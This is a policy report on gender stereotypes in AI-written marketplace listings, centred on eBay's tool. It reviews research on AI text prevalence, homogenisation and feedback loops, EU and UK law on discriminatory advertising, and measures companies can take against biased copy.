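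*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), found significant signs of AI writing on only 10 per cent of English-language pages in July 2026, about a third of Visokay and colleagues' estimate. It used the same web archive and one of the same detectors. Part of the gap probably arises because the Pew figure is the share of pages that the detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues combined two detectors and corrected for AI text that they miss and human text that they wrongly flag. Visokay and colleagues' estimate is therefore sounder, but with a gap this large, neither figure should be quoted without its method.

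*DeGenTWeb* (2026) applied a stricter test than finding some machine-generated text on a page, and classed 7.3 per cent of sampled websites as dominated by such text. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the company Graphite found that the share of new online articles written by AI had stayed at about half since early 2025. AI's share of all pages will still go on rising if it keeps writing half of the new ones, because many existing pages are older than ChatGPT.

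People may also see less AI text than a count of pages suggests. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5 per cent of pages on the least connected sites, such as those of small local businesses, but on 11.6 per cent of pages on the most connected sites. They counted links between sites rather than visitors, but heavily linked sites usually have more readers.

None of these studies counts marketplace listings separately. When eBay introduced its tool, ChannelX (2023), an e-commerce news site, reported that about 30 per cent of US sellers using the app on a given day tried it. More than 95 per cent of those who tried it used the AI's description, with or without edits. eBay now reports more than 300 million listings created with its AI and more than 2 billion live listings. The AI-assisted share of live listings could be lower than the 15 per cent obtained by dividing these figures, because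 the 300 million is a running total that includes items sold long ago. It could also be higher, because sellers can use other companies' tools. eBay could directly count the live listings made with its own tool.

### What AI adds to the copy people would have written

However many listings a tool writes, it adds only the difference between its copy and the copy people would otherwise have written. In an invented example, AI writes 30 per cent of a marketplace's listings, and 10 per cent of these contain a stereotype. People write the rest, and 8 per cent of theirs do. Across the whole marketplace, 8.6 per cent of listings contain a stereotype, compared with 8 per cent if people had written everything:

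0.30 × (10% − 8%) = 0.6 percentage points

The tool is then responsible for about 7 per cent of the stereotyped listings that shoppers see, even though it wrote 35 per cent of them. If all stereotyped listings together had shifted readers by 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect were proportional to their number, the tool would have shifted readers by about 0.0035 standard deviations. That would put about 190 people per million past the threshold instead of 2,800.

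If 12 per cent of human-written listings contained a stereotype, the tool would reduce the total number of listings with stereotypes. Without a human baseline for eBay's descriptions, we cannot tell whether the tool increases or reduces that number.

### Many sellers, few models

When people write their own listings, some of their habits cancel out, as when one seller calls everything flattering and another never uses the word. If sellers' wording varies independently around a norm, the average wording of 100 sellers typically differs from that norm by only a tenth as much as one seller's does. If all 100 use a model with the same habit, nothing cancels out, and the average differs from the norm as much as one seller's wording does.

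Real cases fall between these extremes. For n sellers whose habits have a correlation of r, the typical deviation of the average, as a fraction of one seller's deviation, is

√(r + (1 − r)/n)

With 100 sellers and a hypothetical correlation of 0.25, the result is about one half. Adding more sellers hardly reduces it, because their shared habits remain. But sellers who write their own copy also share a culture, so many of their stereotypes already fail to cancel out. The effect of a common model is limited to any overlap it adds.

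There is good evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, summarises several experiments. Padmakumar and He found that essays by different people were less varied when written with an AI. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from AI improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. Anderson and colleagues found that brainstormed ideas also became more alike, although each participant felt more productive. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which AI use made writing more uniform and influenced the views people expressed.

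However, a more uniform style does not necessarily mean more uniform stereotypes. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* also describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI made the style more uniform and less complex but left the core content unchanged. A thousand listings could share a cheerful tone and use many adjectives without associating women with errands. The studies of essays and stories did not count stereotypes.

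Some measurements of sameness may also be misleading. Researchers often convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and score the similarity of two texts by how closely their embeddings point in the same direction. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) warns that this score responds first to text length. That would be a serious problem for listings, because a tool that turns short notes into full paragraphs changes their length as well as their wording.

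AI can also increase variety. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments in online retail in which people wrote one promotional message for a product and AI produced several, so customers were more likely to see different messages. But ten differently worded advertisements for a baby bottle could still all address busy mothers.

In the model Thejaswi and colleagues analyse, a shared AI removes all differences between writers only if they stop giving any weight to their own style. Otherwise some variety survives, and AI tools that adapt to each writer can preserve more of it. Someone selling an old coat, unlike a novelist, probably has almost no preference about wording and may accept whatever the tool suggests. Sales listings may therefore converge more than most kinds of writing.

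When many sellers use the same AI tool, its mistakes spread more easily but are also easier to correct. If the tool writes that a dress "fits most women" for ten thousand sellers, its provider can remove the phrase from new listings with one change, whereas a marketplace would have to persuade all ten thousand to stop if they had each written it themselves.

### When generated text becomes training data

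Weidinger and colleagues illustrate value lock-in with the way people refer to doctors. Writers used to call an unnamed doctor "he" by default and now also use "she" or "they". A model trained only on older text would keep using "he". If people picked up the habit from the model, developers would then train the next model on their writing, which could slow further change.

Part of this loop already exists. Web pages are a main source of training text, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of them now contain AI-written or AI-edited text. It is less clear whether the loop strengthens stereotypes. *Data Feedback Loops* finds that this depends closely on whether a model's output behaves like a sample from its training data. Suppose 60 per cent of the descriptions of girls' jeans in the training data call them flattering. If the model also calls them flattering 60 per cent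 of the time, adding its output to the next training set leaves that share unchanged. If it instead always chooses the more common option, all its descriptions call the jeans flattering, and the next model learns from data in which the association is stronger.

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) tested the loop in *Fairness Feedback Loops* by training a series of image generators, each on pictures made by the one before it. With a collection of celebrity faces divided by gender, the minority group eventually disappeared from the generated pictures. With another collection, chosen for its balance of race and gender, the pictures deteriorated but the balance between groups survived. They conclude that it is hard to predict which features such a series will lose.

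The researchers also found two ways to resist the effect. When real pictures made up half of the training data, the deterioration was much slower. When they chose training pictures to bring each group closer to a set quota, the models usually treated the groups more equally. A feedback loop can therefore reduce a bias if someone deliberately uses it that way.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, the closest test with text, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a very small language model on about 28,000 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then trained it for five more rounds on biographies it had generated. To measure bias, they had the model choose between two related professions, such as nurse and physician, for real biographies. They then used an index of how much its accuracy differed between men and women in the same profession.

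When the model completed biographies whose openings people had written, the index rose from 13.18 to 19.38 over the five rounds. When it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples, the index rose to 18.82 in the second round and then fell back to 13.45. That fall is not very reassuring, because the model may have lost the stereotype along with most of its other abilities. By then, it scored only 24.63 per cent on a general multiple-choice test with four options per question, about what guessing would achieve.

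Proskurina and colleagues' results are more mixed than the consistent pattern of growing bias they describe. They also tried starting each round from the original model and training it on text from the latest one, which is closer to how a company might build a new model. With human-written openings, the index jumped to 17.51 in the first round but did not climb steadily after that, and it was 17.92 in the fifth. On a separate test using pairs of sentences, the model that had trained continuously on such biographies preferred the stereotyped sentence slightly less often at the end than at the start. The clearest finding is that bias can rise early, before other tests detect a problem. It is unknown whether this happens in models thousands of times larger.

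These experiments used more synthetic text than a commercial developer probably would, and the amount matters. Model collapse is the general deterioration of models trained on their own output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that errors level off at a fairly low rate if developers keep the old human data and add synthetic data to it. *Position* (2025), a paper about the meaning of model collapse, also distinguishes between adding synthetic data and replacing real data with it. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), however, shows mathematically that some damage generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero.

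The disagreement is less relevant to listings than it first appears, because these results concern a model's overall error. A model could make few errors overall and still link women's sunglasses with errands, since that association also appears in human text.

### Whether beliefs can lock in

In the accumulation model, feedback means that the existing shift can increase the next one. Suppose a product adds a shift of s each month and a fraction d of the total fades. If a total shift of S also adds f × S each month, the total settles at s/(d − f) instead of s/d. With s at 0.001 standard deviations, d at 2 per cent and an invented f of 1 per cent, the limit doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 standard deviations. If f is as large as d, the total grows without limit.

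Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, found a similar tipping point in a model of people who consult an AI. The AI learns from its users' opinions, and the users treat what it tells them as independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice. A false belief becomes permanent if the following product is greater than 1:

number of users × the AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI

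With 100 users, this happens once each side gives the other's opinion more than a tenth of the weight it gives its own. Qiu and colleagues note that fact-checking can break the loop, as can people's tendency to trust each opinion less as a group grows.

They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small GPT model, which played people consulting an authority that summarised their own views. On all four topics, including population decline and campaign finance, the group's views converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the researchers had told these simulated people how much to trust the authority, and real people may be less willing to change their views.

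The evidence from real users is weaker. The researchers analysed a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and ChatGPT models to measure how varied the users' ideas about morality, politics and religion were. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. It tended to turn downward when a new version of a model arrived. Among the heaviest users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Other changes at the same time could explain some of this, and the topics people raise with a chatbot are only a rough guide to what they believe.

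Such a loop seems unlikely with coat listings. A chatbot's developer may later train on the opinions users state, but a shopper only reads a description and decides whether to buy the coat. A weak loop could arise if a marketplace trained its tool on the listings that sold best, because shoppers' existing tastes would then shape the copy they see next. Even so, f is probably much smaller for listings than for conversations about politics.

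### What could cancel the accumulation

Changing norms could outweigh the effect of the listings, in which case the harm would be a delay. People already rate women's competence more highly than they used to, despite decades of stereotyped advertising. Suppose views were moving away from a stereotype by 0.02 standard deviations a year, another invented figure. A settled shift of 0.05 in the other direction would put society two and a half years behind where it would otherwise have been, but views would keep improving and the delay would not grow. Many people would still consider that a real harm, especially to girls growing up in those years.

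Model updates can also help, but they don't always. Weidinger and colleagues cite research showing that models handled text from later periods better after training on newer data, but that increasing their size alone did not help. A provider that regularly replaces its model is therefore less likely to preserve the norms of 2021. But eBay's newer model used phrases like "fits most men" more often than the older GPT-3.5 did. Recent training data may reflect newer norms, but it also contains more text generated by earlier models.

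Shoppers also see many other messages, including photographs, reviews and friends' opinions. These cancel the effect of a stereotyped listing only if they contradict the stereotype, as some of the descriptions did in the experiments by Allan and colleagues. If most of them repeat the stereotype, the listing adds little to it, but they don't protect the shopper either.

Finally, some companies have a commercial reason to write inclusively. A brand that sells a dress in twenty sizes could lose customers by calling one of the smaller sizes "a great fit for most". Someone selling a single second-hand dress in size 4 has much less incentive to avoid the phrase, because the people it excludes couldn't wear the dress anyway.

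## Which other rules reach stereotypes in generated advertising

A listing's wording could make it unlawful even though the tool that wrote it is not high-risk. Three examples from Kelly and colleagues' eBay study make good test cases: the size 4 dress called "a great fit for most", pyjamas "designed exclusively for men", and children's jeans described as tough for boys and flattering for girls.

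No EU rule clearly bans any of them. The table shows the likely result under each rule.

| Rule | Who must comply | What must be shown | Are the three texts caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties on the most capable models | The model's developer | A systemic risk | Probably not |
| Digital Services Act | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | A systemic risk, for example to fundamental rights | No single text, but perhaps a pattern |
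| Equal treatment of women and men in goods and services | Anyone who supplies the public | Less favourable treatment because of sex | No, the law excludes advertising content |
| Audiovisual Media Services Directive | Broadcasters, streaming services and video platforms | A commercial that includes or promotes discrimination | No, it does not cover written listings |
| Spanish advertising law | Businesses that advertise | A degrading or discriminatory portrayal of women | Probably not |
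| UK advertising code | Businesses that advertise | A gender stereotype likely to cause harm or serious or widespread offence | Perhaps the jeans |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Traders | A practice likely to distort consumers' decisions | Only if a claim about the product misleads buyers |

### The developer of the underlying model

The AI Act separately requires companies that develop general-purpose AI models to document their models, inform the companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

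*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes the AI Act's definition of systemic risk in full. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable negative effects on, for example, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale to the products built on the models.

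Stereotyped jeans listings can spread at scale, but this risk is hard to describe as "specific" to the capabilities of strong models, because weak models also pose it. GPT-3.5 wrote such listings in 2023, and Rowe and colleagues found gender stereotypes in much smaller models than today's leading ones.

However, Recital 110 of the Act names "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies" among the risks that need attention. Rowe and colleagues also found stronger stereotypes in larger models, which suggests that capability makes some difference. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 papers and list discrimination, including widespread stereotyping, as one of 13 categories of systemic risk. But they recorded the risks the papers discussed without judging whether those risks were plausible.

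The Act left much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers would have to assess. A later draft narrowed this to illegal discrimination, and the third, in March 2025, made assessing it optional. The final code requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

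Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code still mentions non-discrimination among the examples to consider. A developer that considers discrimination and decides that stereotyped sales copy is not a systemic risk has probably followed the code.

These duties would seldom apply to the marketplace itself. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that further trains someone else's model generally becomes a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Further training on e-commerce text would normally take far less.

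### Marketplaces with 45 million users

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, is better suited to harm that builds slowly. It requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks from their services, including their algorithms, at least once a year. These risks include negative effects on fundamental rights such as human dignity and non-discrimination. Platforms must weigh how severe and how probable the effects are, and the preamble suggests also considering how many people they affect and whether they are reversible. An assessor can therefore consider the combined effect of a million listings.

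If the risk is systemic, the platform must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against it. An independent auditor checks compliance every year, and the Commission can fine the platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

The duty applies only to platforms that the Commission has designated. By the end of 2025 the designated marketplaces included Amazon, AliExpress, Zalando, Shein and Temu. eBay, whose tool started this debate, was not designated and so was not subject to the strictest rules.

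Even on Amazon, a stereotyped listing would not itself be a breach. The platform must assess and manage systemic risks, but it has considerable discretion in deciding which risks are systemic. It could reasonably point out that nobody has shown that jeans listings affect anyone's rights. Researchers could help settle this, because the law lets approved researchers request data from designated platforms to study systemic risks. In principle, they could use that data to compare AI-written and human-written listings, which the eBay study did not do.

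All marketplaces, including eBay, must also deal with illegal content once they know about it. *Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024), a legal analysis of biased AI output, adds that a platform may lose its usual protection from liability if it generates the content itself. But this matters only if the text is illegal under some other law, and a stereotype usually isn't.

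### Why equality law leaves out advertising

The most obviously relevant law, the EU's ban on sex discrimination in the supply of goods and services, does not cover advertising content. It applies to people who supply the public, outside private and family life, but under Article 3(3) of the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004) it "shall not apply to the content of media and advertising nor to education". A product description that promotes a pair of pyjamas is almost certainly advertising content.

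The exclusion was a political choice. In June 2003 the press obtained an early draft that went much further. The Irish Times' *EU may target sex discrimination on TV* described it as an attempt to stop television programmes stereotyping men and women, and to ban advertising that failed to respect human dignity. According to The Media Leader's *Plans To Ban Sexist Advertising Are Condemned*, a British advertising institute called the plan "baffling" and prepared to lobby against it. In *Europe is a long way from a sexism directive*, the commissioner responsible, Diamantopoulou (2003), replied that the draft was part of a technical discussion and had circulated only within the Commission.

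By October she had dropped the media from the plan. Minder (2003), who interviewed her for the *Financial Times*, noted that some media companies had feared editorial censorship.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive implementing the principle of equal treatment* (2003) gives the official reasons for excluding media and advertising. The Commission accepted that their portrayal of the sexes raised "serious questions" about dignity, but it wanted to avoid a conflict with media freedom and found no consensus among the groups it had consulted. It also left out areas where the evidence was less clear or where legislation might not solve the problem.

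Björk's account in *How Women in Europe where cheated on a new progressive EU Law* is more hostile. She blames lobbying by insurers, publishers and advertisers, along with governments that did little to support the commissioner. Her account is partisan and relies partly on unofficial information, but she rightly points out that Diamantopoulou had cited a lack of legal basis even though the EU had already used the same treaty article to ban racial discrimination in goods and services. That earlier directive doesn't exclude advertising, so it could apply to a listing that insulted an ethnic group, though a claimant would still have to show discrimination or harassment.

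Parliament's equality committee tried to limit the exclusion so that the law would cover advertisements stating the terms on which people can obtain goods, according to the European Parliament's *Equal treatment between women and men* (2004). The adopted Article 3(3) has no such wording.

The phrase "designed exclusively for men" describes the pyjamas, and a woman can still buy them. If a shop refused to sell them to her, the directive would apply, because the refusal would be an act rather than advertising content. The shop would then have to show that selling only to men served a legitimate aim and was appropriate and necessary.

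The dress example raises a different problem, because body size is not among the grounds protected by the EU equality directives, which are sex, ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted that obesity can amount to a disability in some circumstances, but the case concerned employment, and the EU's ban on disability discrimination does not extend to shopping. EU equality law would therefore not cover phrases about body size even if it applied to advertising.

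### Feryn: discrimination without an identified victim

Employment law is stricter about what employers say. The director of Feryn, a Belgian company that installed garage doors, said publicly that the company would not hire "immigrants" because customers did not want them in their homes. Belgium's equality body sued, although it could not name anyone Feryn had turned away. In 2008 the Court of Justice held that the statement was direct discrimination because it was likely to deter people from applying.

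The court extended this in 2020 to an Italian lawyer who had said on the radio that he would not employ gay people, although he was not recruiting at the time. Hacker and colleagues draw three conditions from the two cases:

1. The statement has a real, not hypothetical, link to an employer's recruitment policy.
2. The speaker has a decisive influence on recruitment, or the affected group believes so.
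3. The statement is public.

A comparable test for shopping would be whether the text expressed a policy about who may buy. All three listings are public, but none states that the seller will turn anyone away. A listing with the words "we do not sell to women" would be much closer to Feryn, but a claimant would still have to overcome the advertising exclusion or rely on an actual refusal.

Feryn shows that a public statement can breach EU law without proof that it injured an individual. The need for such proof is often the obstacle to addressing societal harm. But the injury in Feryn was easy to describe, because people who heard the director had good reason not to apply for a job. A girl who reads in an advertisement that her jeans are flattering doesn't lose a comparable opportunity.

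Hacker and colleagues think AI systems that recommend specific things to buy or book could meet a test like this more easily. If a shopping assistant showed expensive laptops to men and cheap ones to women, the link to what people buy would be much closer than in a jeans listing, and a court might not treat a personal recommendation as advertising content.

### Discrimination that appears only in aggregate

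Hacker and colleagues divide harmful AI output into two groups. Demeaning and abusive content, such as an insult, can do harm in a single text. Inadequate representation, like the distributional stereotypes in Weidinger and colleagues' catalogue, appears only across many outputs, for example when a model nearly always describes people in important jobs as men.

The children's jeans are an example of inadequate representation because the problem is the repeated contrast between boys' and girls' listings. The dress and the pyjamas are closer to non-inclusive language, which Hacker and colleagues also place in this group.

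The paper then compares this output with the main forms of discrimination in EU law. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't justify it. Harassment is unwanted conduct that violates a person's dignity and creates a hostile, degrading or offensive environment.

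Stereotypes, non-inclusive language and unbalanced output generally fall outside all three. For example, Hacker and colleagues conclude that the statement "men are more boring than women" doesn't treat any particular man worse and isn't toxic enough to be harassment, and the jeans listings are much milder than that.

Two German cases help to show where the law draws the line. In 2018 Germany's highest civil court rejected a claim by a woman whose bank addressed her with the masculine word for "customer". The court held that people understood the word to include both sexes, so she had suffered no disadvantage. In 2021 a Frankfurt court ruled against the railway company Deutsche Bahn because its online shop made customers choose between "Mr" and "Ms", which meant a non-binary customer had to deny their own identity to use it. An advert for pyjamas "designed exclusively for men" may annoy a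 woman who likes them, but it doesn't require her to say anything about herself.

One way around the problem is to treat the whole AI system as a single neutral practice, so that a claimant could use statistics from thousands of listings. Hacker and colleagues compare this with a nightclub that employs bouncers. Hiring them is neutral, but a court could examine the arrangement if some of them turned people away because of their ethnicity. A claim against an AI system would still need to show a disadvantage that the law recognises, and a difference in adjectives probably isn't enough.

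The gap in calls to action might support a complaint that the marketplace gives women a worse service. For that to hold, the tool would have to write weaker copy for women's clothes, the weaker copy would have to reduce sales, and most people who sell women's clothes would have to be women. Article 3(3) might not block this complaint, because it would concern the service to sellers rather than the content of an advertisement. But nobody has measured the effect on sales.

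A court would also have to decide what counts as fair output. Suppose a tool mentions hiking in 8 per cent of listings for men's sunglasses and 2 per cent of those for women's. Hacker and colleagues describe several possible standards. The shares could be equal, match the real proportions of men and women who hike, or follow a target, or the tool could choose at random. If more men than women hike, the first two standards conflict, and equality law doesn't specify which to use.

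A pattern of stereotyping is also hard to prove, because each shopper sees only a few listings. For seriously demeaning statements, Hacker and colleagues argue that courts should presume that a model has produced the same statement for other users unless the company proves otherwise. This is sensible because the company has the records. It would not help in the jeans example, because even a proven pattern may not count as discrimination.

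People usually publish the text that AI writes, and they have a right to freedom of expression, so the law requires a disadvantage or a toxic environment before it applies. This keeps courts from judging every clumsy generalisation. A law against repeated stereotypes would need a different limit, perhaps applying to the tool's overall output and not to individual sellers.

### Who would pay

If generated text amounted to unlawful discrimination, the company using the tool would normally be liable, even if it did not know the output was biased. Hacker and colleagues argue that the developer should be jointly liable, because it often causes the problem and is better placed to fix it.

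The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some claims for damages easier to prove. The Commission published it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The withdrawal probably changes little for stereotyped listings because, as Hacker and colleagues pointed out, the proposal covered violations of fundamental rights only where national law already recognised the harm.

The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and they compensate for damage such as injury, destroyed property and lost data. Discrimination alone does not trigger liability, according to their preamble. Data protection law also offers little protection, because a description of jeans contains no information about an identifiable person.

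### Television commercials and national advertising law

The EU's 1989 television directive already banned commercials that discriminated on grounds of race, sex or nationality. This weakens the argument from 2003 that any such rule would threaten media freedom. The current Audiovisual Media Services Directive bans commercials that "include or promote" discrimination based on sex or several other characteristics. It also covers on-demand services, as well as video-sharing platforms for the advertisements they sell themselves.

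The rule applies to moving or still images that accompany programmes or videos, so it doesn't cover a written listing. If a shop turned the jeans descriptions into a commercial with a boy climbing a tree and a girl posing in front of a mirror, the rule would apply. A regulator would then have to decide whether the contrast was discrimination or only a stereotype, since the rule doesn't mention stereotypes.

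Some countries go further. Spain's General Advertising Act bans advertising that presents women in a degrading or discriminatory way. This includes using a woman's body as an object unconnected to the product, and associating women with stereotyped behaviour that undermines the legal order and contributes to violence against women. Public bodies such as the Institute of Women can sue, so enforcement doesn't depend on an individual victim. The Act applies to businesses and professionals, not to private individuals selling their own used clothes.

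Of the three texts, only the jeans listings portray girls in a recognisably stereotyped way. But it would be hard to argue that the word "flattering" contributes to violence, and the law is aimed at much cruder advertising.

Germany has no comparable ban. Its justice minister proposed one in 2016, but parliament never passed it, and complaints about sexist advertising go mainly to the industry's own advertising council. The same tool could therefore face different rules in Spain and Germany.

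The UK has the closest thing to a direct rule. Since June 2019 its advertising codes have banned gender stereotypes that are "likely to cause harm, or serious or widespread offence". The Advertising Standards Authority, whose 2017 review led to the rule, can act on a single complaint and doesn't need an identified victim.

The UK's Advertising Standards Authority published its first rulings under its rule against harmful gender stereotypes in August 2019. It banned a Volkswagen commercial that showed male astronauts and a male long jumper with a prosthetic leg, followed by a woman sitting beside a pram. The authority objected to the contrast between adventurous men and women who were passive or caring for a child. It also banned a Philadelphia cream cheese commercial in which two fathers were so distracted by food that their babies ended up on a conveyor belt. Both companies disputed the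 complaints, and many viewers probably saw the second commercial as just a harmless joke.

The guidance on the UK rule allows advertisers to aim a product at one sex, so the pyjama advertising should be acceptable. But under the same guidance, they should take care when contrasting a daring boy with a caring girl, and should not suggest that a children's product or activity is unsuitable for one sex. A single page that offered "tough jeans for boys, flattering jeans for girls" could therefore break the rule.

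Two separate listings are a harder case because the authority normally judges one advertisement at a time. Unlike the contrast in the Volkswagen commercial, which any viewer could see, the contrast in the jeans is visible only to someone who compares the listings. The code also exempts private classified advertisements, which would include many second-hand listings. Its main sanctions are withdrawal of the advertisement and bad publicity, not fines.

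A report for the European Commission's justice department, described by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, recommends extending the goods and services directive to media and advertising and strengthening the EU audiovisual rules. It also argues that algorithms reinforce stereotypes by adapting advertisements to what consumers supposedly expect. Changing the directive would require all member states to agree, and they had little enthusiasm for the idea in 2003.

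### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is the EU's general law against unfair treatment of consumers. It binds traders, including shops and the marketplace itself, but not private sellers. A practice is unfair if it falls below professional standards and is likely to distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Misleading claims about a product are unfair if they are likely to lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

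The law can therefore apply to a false claim inside a stereotype. If the tool invents the claim that boys' jeans have reinforced knees, and parents buy them for that reason, the shop has misled its customers. Calling girls' jeans "flattering" would usually be allowed because it is an opinion. The law would then protect the parents of boys from a bad purchase without addressing the stereotype about girls.

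The dress listing is unlikely to mislead anyone, because it gives the size next to the claim that the dress fits most people. The pyjama listing could mislead if the cut is actually unisex and the tool made up "designed exclusively for men", because a woman might then not buy a pair that would have suited her. The directive covers decisions not to buy. But a court would want evidence that the phrase was likely to put off a typical shopper, and many women already buy men's pyjamas.

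The directive is meant to protect consumers' economic interests, not to control how advertisements portray people. It deliberately leaves taste and decency to national law, which is why Spain can have its own ban.

The European Commission now wants to replace it with a Digital Fairness Act, a proposal announced in *Making your online experience fairer* (11 November 2026). Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, object to the name because the law would also cover offline practices. They would prefer "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation".

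Most of the new rules concern how companies sell rather than how they describe people. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, lists manipulative design, addictive features, influencer marketing, games, subscriptions, personalised pricing and AI agents that act for consumers. She works for the campaign group European Digital Rights and welcomes much of the proposal, but argues that it leaves users with too much responsibility.

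The rule on personalised advertising comes closest to covering the listing tool. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 12 would prohibit advertisements targeted through profiling if the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive categories of personal data. These categories include ethnic origin and sexual orientation, but not gender. A shop could still guess that an adult visitor was a woman and show her the version of a listing that mentions errands instead of hiking.

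In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't contain it. Even that ban would probably not have covered ordinary stereotypes, since being a woman is not in itself a vulnerability.

The proposal would also let the Commission add new kinds of deceptive interface design to a list of banned practices without a full legislative procedure. Sibony and colleagues want this power to cover the whole list, including offline practices. That would make it easier for the Commission to respond to new sales techniques, but stereotyped advertising copy would first have to count as an unfair practice.

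The proposal would change enforcement more than it would change the treatment of stereotypes. The Commission could itself investigate some infringements across the EU and fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the new rules would apply only 12 months after the law enters into force. The existing directive will therefore probably govern marketplace listings until at least 2028.

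## What companies can do without a legal duty

The marketplace that provides the listing tool can act against stereotypes and exclusionary wording at six points, from the data it feeds into the tool to the complaints it receives after publication. No published study appears to have tested these steps on product descriptions. Kelly and colleagues measured the problem at eBay but didn't test a remedy, so the closest evidence comes from studies of user profiles, shopping histories, job advertisements and product images.

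| Measure | Main cost | What it misses | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove gender from the input | Less specific copy | Gender in titles, photographs and sellers' notes | Gendered words in drafts for products with no gender in their data |
| Instruct the model | Possibly worse copy | Associations the model keeps anyway | Drafts still differ by department, or all sound alike |
| Filter phrases | Extra drafts, and upkeep of the list | Any wording not on the list | Reviewers find problems in texts that passed |
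| Run counterfactual tests before release | Staff time for each new version | Wording that is equally bad for both groups | Complaints about differences the tests didn't find |
| Sample and review output | Staff time for as long as the tool runs | Patterns that no single text reveals | Reviewers disagree about the same text |
| Log complaints | Little | Readers who say nothing | Reviewers find problems that nobody reports |

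More simply, a seller can delete every sentence about the buyer and keep the ones about the coat. This takes a few seconds per listing, but it doesn't change the tool for everyone else.

### Taking gender out of the input

A marketplace needs the department field to put a coat in the right search results, but it doesn't have to pass that field to the model that writes the description. Withholding it could reduce gendered wording. Kelly and colleagues counted about two gendered words per description of clothing, shoes and accessories from each of eBay's models, and one paragraph about a pair of track pants used "boy" four times.

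Adding context to a prompt may also widen gender gaps. Islam found larger gaps when the prompt combined the reader's gender with a region and a theme, although the set without that context was very small.

Removing the department field may achieve little if the listing tool reads the seller's photograph, because the model may still guess the gender from the image. *Revealing Gender Bias in Language Models through Fashion Image Captioning* (2025) tested three chatbots. When the prompt gave no gender, GPT-4o and Grok often assigned one to fashion images, while Copilot more often wrote neutral captions.

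Leaving the user group out of a prompt doesn't make the images neutral either. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 8,000 images of everyday products such as cars and sofas, using prompts that named a group of users or none. The images made without a named group looked most like those for middle-aged people and white people, and least like those for elderly people and women.

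Size is a separate problem, because someone buying a single second-hand dress needs to know it. The provider could withhold the size from the model and have ordinary software add "Size 4" to the finished text. The model could then no longer describe a size 4 as "a great fit for most", though it could still write that the dress suits every body.

### Telling the model to avoid stereotypes

Instructing the model to avoid bias is the easiest measure to try, but the results are mixed. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) tested an instruction that asked for diverse user profiles and neutral descriptions without stereotypes. The instruction produced no statistically significant improvement on any kind of bias.

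In *The LLM Wears Prada*, Luca, Beneduce and colleagues (2025) had five models guess the gender of Amazon customers from their purchases. Asking the models to avoid stereotypes made them less certain, and they gave no usable answer in 2 to 7 per cent of cases. Some product associations looked less stereotyped, but in their explanations the models still treated items such as electronic cables as signs of a male buyer. *Auto-Search and Refinement* (2025) warns that hand-written instructions of this kind can make a model worse at its normal tasks, so a provider should also check the quality of the copy.

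Choi and colleagues got a better result with product images. Adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompt reduced the differences between groups by 30.9 per cent on average across three image generators. With two of the three, however, the images within each group became more alike, as if one safe design had replaced several stereotypes. This increase was not statistically significant overall, but a marketplace that compared only men's and women's listings would miss it.

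The tool could also write a men's and a women's version and merge them, so that the text described the children's jeans as both tough and flattering for everyone. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, merged answers this way, and the result was more informative than either original in 78 per cent of cases. But they had found no significant gender bias in whole question categories before merging, so their study is better evidence that merging makes answers fuller than that it reduces stereotypes.

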